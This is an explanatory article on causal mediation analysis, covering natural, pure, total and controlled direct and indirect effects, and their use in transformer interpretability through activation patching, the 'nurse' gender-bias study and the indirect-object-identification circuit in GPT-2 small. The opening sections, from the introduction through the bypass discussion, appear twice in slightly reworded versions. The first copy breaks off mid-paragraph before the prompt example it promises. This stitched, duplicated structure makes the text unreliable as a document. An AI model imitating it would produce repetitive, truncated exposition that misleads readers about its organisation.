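# Natural direct and indirect effects in neural networks

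## Treatments, mediators and a transformer read as a causal model

Causal mediation analysis is a branch of causal inference that studies how a cause produces its effect. A drug may help patients through its own chemistry or by changing something else they do, and simply comparing treated with untreated patients does not separate these effects. Mediation analysis estimates how much of the effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and how much does not. The best-known measures of these two parts are the natural indirect effect and the natural direct effect, respectively. Statisticians, epidemiologists and computer scientists developed the theory for studying human populations. Since 2020, researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, have applied it to language models. In this setting, the cause is a change in the model's input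 text, the mediator is a small part of the network, and the outcome is the model's prediction of the next word.

### The drug, the headache and the aspirin

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives an example that later writers keep returning to. A drug gives some patients a headache, and patients with headaches tend to take aspirin. The aspirin may act on the disease itself, and it may also strengthen or weaken the drug's effect. The manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still work if it no longer caused headaches, since patients would then have one less reason to take aspirin.

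A structural causal model turns such a story into variables and equations. Here three equations will do:

- headache = f₁(drug, u₁)
- aspirin = f₂(headache, u₂)
- recovery = f₃(drug, aspirin, u₃)

Each equation represents a mechanism that determines the variable on the left from those on the right. The mechanism runs in only one direction, so a headache leads to aspirin, but making somebody take aspirin does not give them a headache. Headache does not appear in the third equation, which means that, in this model, a headache can affect the disease only through the aspirin. The u's are background conditions, which cover everything about the patient that the model leaves unexplained, such as a tendency to headaches from other causes or an aversion to pills. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, equates a unit, the individual case on which a causal quantity is defined, with its list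 of background conditions, so two patients with the same u's count as the same unit.

An intervention replaces one equation with a constant and leaves the others unchanged. Locking the medicine cabinet replaces the second equation with "aspirin = 0". The headache remains, and the drug and the absence of aspirin now determine recovery. This assumes that the equations are autonomous, meaning that f₃ stays the same function when f₂ is changed. Pearl calls a system of equations structural only if it meets this condition.

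Interventions make it simple to calculate a counterfactual for one unit. To find what would have happened to a patient on the drug, we keep the patient's u's, set the drug to "taken", and solve the equations for recovery. Pearl writes the counterfactual outcome as Yₓ(u), the value Y would have had in unit u if the treatment had been x. Many authors omit the u and write Y(x), which is more convenient when there are two interventions. Y(x, m) is then the outcome with the treatment set to x and the mediator M set to m. The symbol x* denotes the reference value of the treatment, from which changes are measured.

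In an example from Pearl, a patient takes aspirin if and only if he receives a drug, and the drug works on him only when aspirin is present. If we also assume that aspirin alone does nothing for him, and write Y(drug, aspirin) for his outcome with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", then Y(1, 1) = 1 and Y(1, 0) = Y(0, 1) = Y(0, 0) = 0. Without intervention, he takes either both or neither. Only an experimenter can create the other two states, by giving him the drug and withholding the aspirin, or by withholding the drug and giving him as much aspirin as he would have taken with it. Direct and indirect effects depend on these mixed states. We can't find out how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment without treating him, whereas we can run a computer program again under the other condition.

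### The transformer's equations

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's language models. It takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token that might come next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it in a way that suits causal analysis well. The network first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Each token position has its own residual stream, which starts as the embedding and does no processing of its own. Every later part of the network reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the embedding plus the sum of all the outputs so far.

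A layer makes two such additions:

- stream after attention = stream before + the outputs of all the layer's attention heads
- stream after the layer = stream after attention + the output of the layer's MLP

An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones ("attending" more to those with higher weights), combines information from their streams in those proportions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The heads in a layer run in parallel, so none uses another's output. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) consists of neurons that work on one position at a time. Each neuron adds its own fixed pattern of numbers to the stream, scaled by an amount that depends on the stream's contents at that position. After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final position into scores called logits,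 one for each token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. One complete run from text to logits is a forward pass. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model often studied in this literature, has 12 layers of 12 heads each, or 144 heads in total.

A transformer is already a structural causal model. The survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network's computation graph is the full causal graph from input to output. A researcher may treat a neuron, a head, a whole layer or a group of these as a variable in that graph. The input text is the treatment, and the outcome is a number computed from the logits. An epidemiologist has to guess at f₂ and f₃, whereas here the network's code and weights specify the functions. Autonomy also holds, because overwriting one head's output leaves the weights of every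 other head unchanged. Once the text is fixed, no background conditions vary, because a forward pass involves no chance. Any random choice among likely next words happens after the logits are computed.

### Why every head has a bypass

In the aspirin story, one could imagine a drug that affects the disease only by making people take aspirin. An attention head in a transformer is never the only route from input to output. For example, head 9 of layer 9 in GPT-2 small (head 9.9, counting from zero) adds its output to a stream that already holds the embedding and the outputs of nine earlier layers. The other eleven heads of layer 9 add their outputs to the same stream. All of this reaches layer 10 and eventually the logits, whatever head 9.9 contributes. The routes from input to output that avoid a mediator make up its bypass. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple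 Mediators*, stress that the transformer's design guarantees a bypass for any single component. Eliminating the bypass would require treating the entire stream at some depth, at all positions together, as the mediator.

The shortest bypass skips every layer and carries a token's embedding straight down the stream into the logits. Elhage and colleagues show that this path can only contribute statistics about which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". In a toy transformer with a single attention layer and no MLP, the logits are the sum of this path's contribution and one term for each head, if we ignore the rescaling of the stream that real models perform. In deeper networks, later heads and neurons respond to the mediator's output and the bypass mixed together, and their response is not a simple sum of the two.

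### Clean runs, corrupted runs and patching

Most experiments on a language model start with a pair of prompts. The clean prompt contains what the model needs for the behaviour under study. The corrupted prompt is nearly the same but leaves that out. *Causality ≠ Invariance*, a study of how models pick up a task from examples, uses a short pair.

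## Treatments, mediators and a transformer read as a causal model

Causal mediation analysis is a branch of causal inference that studies how a cause produces its effect. A drug may help patients through its own chemistry or by changing something else they do, and comparing treated with untreated patients cannot distinguish the two. Mediation analysis measures how much of the effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and how much does not. The best-known measures of these two parts are the natural indirect effect and the natural direct effect, respectively. Statisticians, epidemiologists and computer scientists developed the theory with human populations in mind. Since 2020, researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, have applied it to language models. In this work, the cause is a change in the model's input text, the mediator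 is a small part of the network, and the outcome is the model's prediction of the next word.

### The drug, the headache and the aspirin

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives an example that later writers keep returning to. A drug gives some patients headaches, for which they tend to take aspirin. The aspirin may affect the disease itself, and it may also strengthen or weaken the drug. Suppose the manufacturer finds a way to eliminate the headaches, so that patients have less reason to take aspirin. Will the drug still work?

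A structural causal model turns such a story into variables and equations. Here three equations will do:

- headache = f₁(drug, u₁)
- aspirin = f₂(headache, u₂)
- recovery = f₃(drug, aspirin, u₃)

Each equation represents a mechanism that determines the variable on the left from those on the right. The mechanism runs in only one direction. A headache leads somebody to take aspirin, but forcing them to take aspirin does not give them a headache. Leaving headache out of the third equation amounts to claiming that a headache can affect the disease only through the aspirin. The u's are background conditions, which cover everything about the patient that the model leaves unexplained, such as a tendency to headaches from other causes or an aversion to pills. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) equates a unit, the individual case to which a causal question applies, with its list of background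 conditions, so two patients with the same u's are identical in the model.

An intervention replaces one equation with a constant and leaves the others unchanged. For example, locking the medicine cabinet replaces the second equation with "aspirin = 0". The headache remains, and recovery now depends on the drug without any aspirin. This assumes that the equations are autonomous, so f₃ stays the same function whatever anyone does to f₂. Pearl requires this for a system of equations to be called structural.

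Interventions let us calculate a counterfactual for one unit. To find what would have happened to this patient on the drug, we keep the patient's u's, set the drug to "taken", and solve the equations for recovery. Pearl writes the answer as Yₓ(u), the value the outcome Y would have had in unit u if the treatment had been x. Many authors write Y(x) and leave the u implicit, which is more convenient when there are two interventions. Y(x, m) is then the outcome with the treatment set to x and the mediator M set to m. The symbol x* marks the reference value of the treatment, from which a study measures changes.

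One of Pearl's patients takes aspirin if and only if he receives the drug, and the drug works on him only when aspirin is present. We also assume that aspirin alone does nothing for him. If we write his outcome as Y(drug, aspirin), with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", then Y(1, 1) = 1 and Y(1, 0) = Y(0, 1) = Y(0, 0) = 0. Without intervention, he has either both the drug and aspirin or neither. An experimenter can create the other two states by giving him the drug and withholding the aspirin, or by withholding the drug and giving him as much aspirin as he would have taken on it. Direct and indirect effects depend on these mixed states. This is a problem with people because nobody can find out how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment without treating him, whereas a computer program can be run again with a different input.

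### The transformer's equations

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most of today's language models. It takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a score for every token that might come next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works in a way that suits causal analysis. The network first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. This is the starting value of what the paper calls the residual stream, and each token position has its own. The stream does no processing itself. Every later part of the network reads from it and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the embedding plus the sum of all the outputs so far.

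A layer makes two such additions:

- stream after attention = stream before + the outputs of all the layer's attention heads
- stream after the layer = stream after attention + the output of the layer's MLP

An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns weights to the current token and the earlier ones (it "attends" to them), collects information from their streams in those proportions, and writes the result into the current position's stream. The heads in a layer work in parallel, without access to one another's output. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) consists of neurons that work on one position at a time. Each neuron adds its own fixed pattern of numbers to the stream, in an amount that depends on the stream's contents at that position. After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final position into scores called logits, one for each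 token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. A run from text to logits is called a forward pass. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used throughout this literature, has 12 layers of 12 heads each, or 144 heads.

A transformer can be read as a structural causal model without adding anything to it. As Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a network's computation graph is already the full causal graph from input to output. A researcher may treat a neuron, a head, a whole layer or a group of these as a variable in it. The input text is the treatment, and the outcome is some number computed from the logits. The functions f₂ and f₃, which an epidemiologist has to guess at, are given by the network's code and weights. The model also satisfies autonomy, because overwriting one head's output leaves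 the weights of every other head unchanged. For a given text, no background conditions vary, because a forward pass involves no chance and any random choice among likely next words comes after the logits.

### Why every head has a bypass

In the aspirin story, a drug could act on the disease only by making people take aspirin, but an attention head in a transformer is never the only route from input to output. For example, head 9 of layer 9 in GPT-2 small (head 9.9, counting from zero) adds its output to a stream that already holds the embedding and the outputs of nine earlier layers. The other eleven heads of layer 9 add their outputs to the same stream. These other contributions reach layer 10 and eventually the logits, whatever head 9.9 contributes. A mediator's bypass consists of every route from input to output that avoids it. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) stress in *The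 Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the transformer's design guarantees a bypass for any component. Eliminating the bypass would require treating the entire stream at some depth, at all positions together, as the mediator.

The shortest bypass skips every layer and carries a token's embedding straight down the residual stream to the logits. Elhage and colleagues show that this direct path can only contribute statistics about which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". In a toy transformer with one attention layer and no MLP, the logits are the sum of this path and one term per head, ignoring the rescaling that real models apply to the stream. In deeper networks, later heads and neurons respond to a mixture of the mediator's output and the bypass, and their response is in general not a simple sum of the two.

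### Clean runs, corrupted runs and patching

Experiments of this kind mostly start from a pair of prompts. The clean prompt contains the information the model needs for the behaviour under study, and the corrupted prompt is similar but lacks that information. In an example from *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), the clean prompt lists two pairs of opposites, Hot → Cold and Big → Small, and then gives the word "Clean" for the model to complete the pair. The corrupted prompt changes the first two pairs to House → Cold and Eagle → Small. These examples no longer show that the task is to give the opposite, so they no longer indicate that the answer is "Dirty".

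In patching, the researcher runs the network on one prompt and stores the activation of a chosen component, meaning its numerical output. The researcher then runs the network on the other prompt and replaces the component's activation with the stored one. Everything downstream recomputes from the altered stream, while the bypass still carries the second prompt, and the researcher reads off the logits. In causal terms, this is an intervention of the sort described above, which replaces the component's equation with a constant. The constant is the value that the component takes under a different input, so the patched run corresponds to the patient who goes without the drug but takes the aspirin that a treated patient would take.

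Patching clean activations into a corrupted run is called denoising, and patching corrupted activations into a clean run is called noising. The operation as a whole has several names, including activation patching, causal tracing and interchange intervention. The replacement activations do not have to come from a single partner prompt. *Causality ≠ Invariance* inserts an average over clean runs, and Mueller and colleagues list zeros and random noise among the other choices in use.

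### "The nurse said that"

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (natural-language processing), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) adapted Pearl's example by replacing the aspirin with a neuron, so that the input influences the neuron, which in turn influences the output. They studied gender bias in GPT-2. In their worked example, the prompt "The nurse said that" gives "she" a probability of 22.4 per cent and "he" 3.1 per cent. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes these to 2.4 and 31.5 per cent. The outcome they measure is the probability of "he" divided by that of "she", which rises from about 0.14 to about 13.1.

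The nurse sentence is the reference input x*, and the sentence about a man is the changed input x. "Man" specifies a gender by definition, while "nurse" only suggests one, which makes the contrast useful. For professions with a male stereotype, such as doctor, the replacement is "woman", and the probability of "she" is the numerator of the outcome. Combining 17 sentence templates with 169 professions gives 2,873 prompts, and each prompt is a unit, as a patient is in a trial. The mediators are neurons at the position of the profession word. Neither the reference sentence nor the changed one has a right answer, so the labels "clean" and "corrupted" don't fit them well.

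### Indirect object identification

The other recurring task has a right answer. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The sensible next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so they call the task indirect object identification (IOI). It can be solved by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains.

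The outcome is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averages 3.56 across 100,000 such sentences, and the model gives the correct name the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of them. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

The corrupted prompts, which Wang and colleagues label pABC, replace all the names with three different new ones, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". This keeps the grammar but removes the repeated name that the recipe relies on. Swapping Mary and John would not remove the repetition, because one of them would still occur twice. Every name, place and object in the data is a single token long, which keeps positions aligned across sentences. Vaidvanathan and colleagues pair each IOI sentence with a pABC sentence as its baseline, so in the notation above the corrupted prompt is x*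 and the clean prompt is x.

By tracing influence backwards from the logits, Wang and colleagues arrived at a circuit, a subset of the network that does most of the work on the task. It has 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend from the last position to "Mary" and copy that name to the output |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying when the name movers are out of action |
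| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to, and so work against the right answer |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject (S) |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
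| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition by another mechanism, using what the previous token heads wrote |

Wang and colleagues were surprised to find the backup heads. When they knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads had changed their behaviour. The backup heads are also the most loosely defined of the seven groups. They are the eight heads that passed an arbitrary threshold after that knockout, and only four of them behave much like name movers. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative name movers help the model hedge against confident mistakes.

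Vaidvanathan and colleagues still use this circuit as their main test case in 2026, and call it the nearest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model. Researchers worked out its labels by hand, partly by disabling whole groups of heads, so the labels offer an independent check on methods that score one head at a time. However, they do not fully explain how GPT-2 small does the task. When all the other heads are replaced with averages, the circuit's 26 heads retain 87 per cent of the logit difference. Wang and colleagues also left the MLPs out of the circuit, although the model can no longer do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are knocked out.

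## Total, controlled direct, natural direct and natural indirect effects

Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, asked how epidemiologists could separate the direct effect of an exposure from its effect through an intermediate variable. The most common method was to adjust for the intermediate, roughly by comparing exposed and unexposed people with the same value of it. Robins and Greenland showed that this can give a biased answer. They also found that when the exposure and the intermediate interact to cause disease, even a trial that randomises both cannot separate the direct effect from the indirect one. With such an interaction, the direct effect also depends on the value of the intermediate, so they distinguished a "pure" and a "total" version of each effect.

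### Four outcomes for one person

Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, use the example of a trial that randomly assigns people to smoke or to give up. The mediator is whether a person has high blood pressure a month later, and the outcome is whether they have had a heart attack by the end of three months. We can take giving up as the reference x* and smoking as x. M(x*) is then the blood pressure this person would have after giving up, and M(x) is what they would have if they smoked. Two treatments and two mediator values make four outcomes:

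| | Blood pressure as after giving up | Blood pressure as after smoking |
|---|---|---|
| **Gives up** | Y(x*, M(x*)) | Y(x*, M(x)) |
| **Smokes** | Y(x, M(x*)) | Y(x, M(x)) |

Two of these can occur without interfering with the person's blood pressure. Y(x*, M(x*)) is the same as Y(x*), and Y(x, M(x)) is the same as Y(x), because giving people the blood pressure they would have had anyway changes nothing. The other two are cross-world counterfactuals, which combine one treatment with the mediator value from the other. For example, Y(x, M(x*)) is this person's outcome as a smoker with the blood pressure he or she would have had as a non-smoker.

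Each effect is a difference between two of the four outcomes:

| Effect | Definition for one unit | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect (TE) | Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*)) | Treatment and mediator |
| Pure direct effect (PDE) | Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x*, M(x*)) | Treatment only, with the mediator at its x* value |
| Total direct effect (TDE) | Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x)) | Treatment only, with the mediator at its x value |
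| Pure indirect effect (PIE) | Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*)) | Mediator only, with the treatment at x* |
| Total indirect effect (TIE) | Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x*)) | Mediator only, with the treatment at x |

A pure effect starts from the reference state and changes one thing. A total effect changes the same thing after the other has already moved to its x value. The gap between them is the mediated interaction:

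INT = TE − PDE − PIE = Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x*, M(x)) + Y(x*, M(x*))

Grouping the four terms in pairs shows that the total direct and indirect effects differ from their pure versions by the same interaction: INT = TDE − PDE = TIE − PIE. If INT is zero, the pure and total versions are equal, so we can speak of "the" direct effect and "the" indirect effect.

Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, give medical examples of a pure indirect effect and of mediated interaction. High radiation exposure damages the gonads, and the damage can cause infertility even if the exposure stops. A person with the same damage and no exposure would be just as infertile, so this is a pure indirect effect. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, which can lead to cancer, but the inflammation regresses once the reflux has gone. In this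 simplified account, inflammation without reflux never causes cancer, so the pure indirect effect is zero. Reflux without inflammation doesn't cause cancer either, so the whole effect is mediated interaction.

### Prescriptive and descriptive questions

Pearl arrived at much the same definitions in 2001, starting from the kinds of question that people ask about direct effects. Take an untreated patient in the aspirin story. In what Pearl calls a prescriptive question, the investigator picks an aspirin level m and asks whether the patient would do better on the drug than off it at that level. The answer is the controlled direct effect:

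CDE(m) = Y(x, m) − Y(x*, m)

In a descriptive question, the investigator asks whether the drug would help if the patient kept taking exactly as much aspirin as he does without the drug. That amount is M(x*), so the answer is Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x*, M(x*)). Pearl calls this the natural direct effect, and Robins and Richardson point out that it is the same as Robins and Greenland's pure direct effect. It involves a nested counterfactual, meaning that one hypothetical (the aspirin he would take untreated) is part of another (his recovery if treated).

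These effects can differ widely, as in Pearl's example of a patient who takes aspirin only when he is on the drug and needs both to recover. The drug's controlled direct effect on his recovery is 1 if he takes aspirin both with and without the drug, and 0 if he takes it in neither case. The natural direct effect keeps his aspirin intake at what it would be without the drug, which is none, so it is also 0, even though the drug also acts on his disease directly.

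A natural direct effect of zero therefore does not prove that there is no direct path. Controlled direct effects can establish that one exists because, as Robins and Richardson note, a non-zero value at any level of the mediator implies a path from treatment to outcome that avoids the mediator. The natural direct effect measures how much the treatment changes the outcome along that path when the mediator keeps the value it would have had without the treatment.

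For a single patient, the natural direct effect is the controlled direct effect at m = M(x*). In a population, M(x*) can differ between patients, so there may be no single m at which the average controlled direct effect equals the average natural direct effect.

### From one unit to an average

The average effects are the expected values of the unit-level effects, taken over all units:

- average TE = E[Y(x)] − E[Y(x*)]
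- average CDE(m) = E[Y(x, m)] − E[Y(x*, m)]
- average PDE = E[Y(x, M(x*))] − E[Y(x*)]
- average PIE = E[Y(x*, M(x))] − E[Y(x*)]

The total direct and total indirect effects are averaged in the same way. The controlled direct effect sets the mediator to the same value m for everybody, while the natural effects use M(x*) and M(x), which vary from person to person.

Suppose a population consists of two patients, Ann and Bob, and neither recovers without the drug. Off the drug, Ann takes aspirin and Bob doesn't. The drug cures Ann only if she takes aspirin, and Bob only if he doesn't. Both would recover on the drug if their aspirin use stayed as it is off the drug, so the average natural direct effect is 1. The drug would cure only Ann if we gave both patients aspirin, and only Bob if we gave it to neither. The average controlled direct effect is therefore ½ at either aspirin level, which understates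 the drug's direct effect when each patient keeps their own level.

Pearl's drug manufacturer faces this situation with the headache-free drug, which disables the arrow from drug to headache but leaves the other causes of headaches alone. Setting "headache" to zero for everybody would misrepresent the new drug, because it would also remove headaches from those other causes. The controlled direct effect does not predict how well the new drug will work, because patients will still take different amounts of aspirin for their own reasons, and the drug's effectiveness may vary with those reasons.

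In a 1996 discrimination case, *Carson versus Bethlehem Steel*, a US court said the central question was whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race, age or sex "and everything else had been the same". Pearl reads this as a natural direct effect. With men as x*, women as x and qualifications as the mediator, it is the expected change in the hiring of men if employers treated men's applications as though they came from women. The natural indirect effect is the expected change if men instead had the qualifications that women have. *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (Pearl, 2014) links these effects to two competing policies: gender-blind hiring, which would act on the direct effect, and educational reform, which would act on the indirect effect.

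Robins and Richardson describe a third definition of a direct effect, which avoids cross-world counterfactuals. The principal stratum direct effect is the effect of the treatment on units whose mediator it doesn't change, where M(x) = M(x*). Any effect on these units must be direct. If the treatment changes every unit's mediator, the effect is undefined. They consider this quite likely when the mediator is continuous or high-dimensional. An attention head's output is both, and almost any change of prompt will alter it at least slightly, so this definition is of little use for language models.

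### Why there is no controlled indirect effect

The indirect effect has a natural version but no controlled one. We isolate the direct effect by holding the mediator constant, which blocks every path through it. To isolate the indirect effect the same way, we would have to hold constant a variable on the direct path. In the aspirin model, that path is a single arrow from drug to recovery, so there is no variable on it to hold constant. Holding the drug itself constant would block the direct effect, but it would also stop the drug from changing the patient's aspirin use.

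Pearl defines the natural indirect effect as Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*)), the change in outcome when the patient stays off the drug but takes as much aspirin as he would have taken on it. The change in aspirin has to be the one the drug would cause for this to be an effect of the drug. Moving his aspirin between two chosen levels would measure aspirin's effect on the disease, which would be the same even if the drug had no influence on aspirin. Since there is no controlled version, Pearl often calls this just "the indirect effect". It is the pure indirect effect in the table above.

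Until then, Pearl had thought that the indirect effect had no operational meaning, as he wrote in 2000. The 2001 paper argues that some practical decisions correspond to disabling a causal path. A firm may want to know what a decision would achieve if its competitor never heard of it, which is a natural direct effect. It may also want to know what would happen if it bluffed and the competitor reacted to a decision the firm had not taken, which is a natural indirect effect. Patching similarly makes everything downstream of the patched component react to that component as if the input had changed, when it has not.

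Pearl also notes that a more detailed model might include variables on the direct route, which one could then fix. A neural network provides such a model, so the obstacle he describes applies more to the coarse three-variable model than to the network itself.

### A worked example

Let B be whatever the bypass carries and M the mediator's value, both single numbers, and let the output be

Y = B + M + B·M

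On the reference input x*, B = 0 and M = 1. On the changed input x, B = 1 and M = 3. The four outcomes are:

| | M = 1, as on x* | M = 3, as on x |
|---|---|---|
| **B = 0, as on x\*** | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 3 + 0 = 3 |
| **B = 1, as on x** | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 |

The output rises from 1 to 7, which gives these effects:

- TE = 7 − 1 = 6
- PDE = 3 − 1 = 2
- PIE = 3 − 1 = 2
- INT = 6 − 2 − 2 = 2
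- TDE = 7 − 3 = 4
- TIE = 7 − 3 = 4

Both mixed outcomes equal 3 only by coincidence, so the direct and indirect effects need not be equal in general. The interaction comes from the product B·M. B rises by 1 and M by 2, so the interaction is 1 × 2 = 2. If either B or M did not change, the interaction would be zero.

With M fixed at m, changing the input changes the output from m to 1 + 2m, so CDE(m) = 1 + m. This gives the pure direct effect of 2 at m = 1, the mediator's reference value, and the total direct effect of 4 at m = 3. If we set M to zero, a value it takes under neither input, the direct effect is 1, which equals neither the pure nor the total direct effect.

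The total effect is 6, but the pure direct and indirect effects add up to 4. The total direct and indirect effects add up to 8 because they count the interaction twice. We have to add the pure effect of one kind to the total effect of the other to get 6, as in PDE + TIE = 2 + 4 or TDE + PIE = 4 + 2.

All of these effects are differences. Pearl also allows ratios, though differences are far more common. On a ratio scale, the change of input multiplies the output by 7, and changing B alone or M alone multiplies it by 3. Changing both together therefore multiplies the output by less than the product of the separate ratios (3 × 3 = 9), but increases it by more than the sum of the separate differences. So the sign of an interaction can depend on the scale used to measure the outcome.

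### Reversing the change

Pearl's 2001 paper has no separate names for the total direct and total indirect effects. It obtains them by running the change backwards, from x to x*. In that direction x is the reference, so the natural direct effect changes the treatment from x to x* while the mediator keeps its x value:

PDE(x → x*) = Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x))

Subtracting this from the natural indirect effect of the forward change gives

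PIE(x* → x) − PDE(x → x*) = [Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*))] − [Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x))]

The cross-world outcome Y(x*, M(x)) cancels, which leaves Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*)), the total effect. This is Pearl's Theorem 3, which also has a mirror image with the direct and indirect effects exchanged:

- TE(x* → x) = PIE(x* → x) − PDE(x → x*)
- TE(x* → x) = PDE(x* → x) − PIE(x → x*)

In the worked example, the direct effect of the reverse change is 3 − 7 = −4, and 2 − (−4) = 6, which is the total effect. Pearl admits that these relationships look strange. They look less strange given that the reverse direct effect, with its sign flipped, is the total direct effect of the forward change. The first equation then reads TE = PIE + TDE, and the second reads TE = PDE + TIE.

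The choice of reference input therefore matters. If the prompt with B = 1 and M = 3 were the reference, the total effect would be −6 and the pure direct and indirect effects would be −4 each. The interaction would still be +2, because exchanging x and x* leaves its formula unchanged. Swapping the prompts turns the total direct and indirect effects into pure ones with the opposite sign. Two researchers who run the same network on the same pair of prompts can therefore report "natural" effects of different sizes just because they chose different reference prompts.

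In a linear model, the direction makes no difference apart from the sign. Pearl's 2014 paper uses the example of a school programme T that affects exam scores Y, partly by changing how much homework M a student does:

- m = αt + u_M
- y = βt + γm + u_Y

Moving a student into the programme changes t from 0 to 1. The direct effect is β, the indirect effect is αγ, and the total effect is β + αγ. The controlled direct effect is β at every level of homework. Taking the student out of the programme has a direct effect of −β and an indirect effect of −αγ, so subtracting a reverse effect in Theorem 3 is the same as adding the forward effect, which gives TE = PDE + PIE. Linearity is sufficient for this sum but not necessary. For one unit, the sum requires only that INT be zero, as it is for Y = B² + M².

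Before counterfactual definitions, researchers who used linear models usually calculated the indirect effect either by multiplying α by γ or by subtracting the direct effect from the total. The two methods agree in a linear model. In the worked example, subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total gives 6 − (1 + m) = 5 − m, so the supposed indirect effect would be 5, 2 or 0 if we fixed the mediator at 0, 3 or 5, respectively. Subtraction can also give a nonzero result when there is no mediation. If M stayed at 1 on both inputs, the total effect would be 3 − 1 = 2 and CDE(0) would still be 1. The difference of 1 cannot be an indirect effect, because the mediator does not change.

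Robins and Greenland subtracted the controlled direct effect from the total effect to estimate how much of the disease caused by an exposure could be prevented by controlling the mediator. A health authority may well want this estimate, but it includes any effect that arises from the exposure interacting with a mediator the exposure has not changed.

### One name for two effects

"Natural indirect effect" now has two meanings. Pearl uses it for the pure indirect effect, with the treatment held at x*, while the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele uses it for the total indirect effect, with the treatment held at x. Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain in a footnote that they follow VanderWeele because patching experiments that measure the total version are more common. But their main text cites Pearl's 2001 paper for the definition, so a reader who skips the footnote could easily assume the two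 quantities are the same.

Some statisticians avoid the problem with longer names. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* always puts "pure" or "total" before "natural". *mediate intro*, a manual entry for the widely used statistics program Stata, also explains the longer names, but Stata's default output labels the total natural indirect effect "NIE" and the pure natural direct effect "NDE".

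| Source | PDE | TDE | PIE | TIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robins and Greenland | Pure direct | Total direct | Pure indirect | Total indirect |
| Pearl | Natural direct (NDE) | Minus the NDE of the reverse change | Natural indirect (NIE) | Minus the NIE of the reverse change |
| *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* | Pure natural direct (PNDE) | Total natural direct (TNDE) | Pure natural indirect (PNIE) | Total natural indirect (TNIE) |
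| Stata | NDE | TNDE | PNIE | NIE |
| Vaidvanathan and colleagues | PDE | PDE + INT | PIE | NIE |

In the Stata manual's example, which has 2,000 observations, the treatment lowers the average outcome by 4.78. Stata reports an "NIE" of −3.48, or 73 per cent of the total effect. Pearl's natural indirect effect, which Stata prints only on request, is −4.09, or 85 per cent. This pure effect is larger in magnitude because it excludes the interaction of +0.61, which has the opposite sign.

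Pearl objects to VanderWeele's usage for two reasons. First, if the natural indirect effect is defined as the total effect minus the natural direct effect, the direct and indirect effects must sum to the total, so the fact that they do is uninformative. Second, this indirect effect is for the change from x to x*, while the total and direct effects are for the change from x* to x, which makes them hard to compare. The second objection seems less serious, because Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x*)) can equally be read as a forward change in the mediator, from M(x*) to M(x), in a unit that has already received the treatment.

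Pearl's paper gives a sensible interpretation of both quantities. The total effect minus the natural direct effect is the part of the response *owed to* mediation, which would disappear if the mediator stopped responding to the treatment. The natural indirect effect is the part *explained by* mediation, which the mediator's response would produce without the direct route. In the worked example, 4 of the 6 units are owed to mediation and 2 are explained by it. For the patient whose drug works only with aspirin, the whole recovery is owed to mediation, but none of it is explained by mediation.

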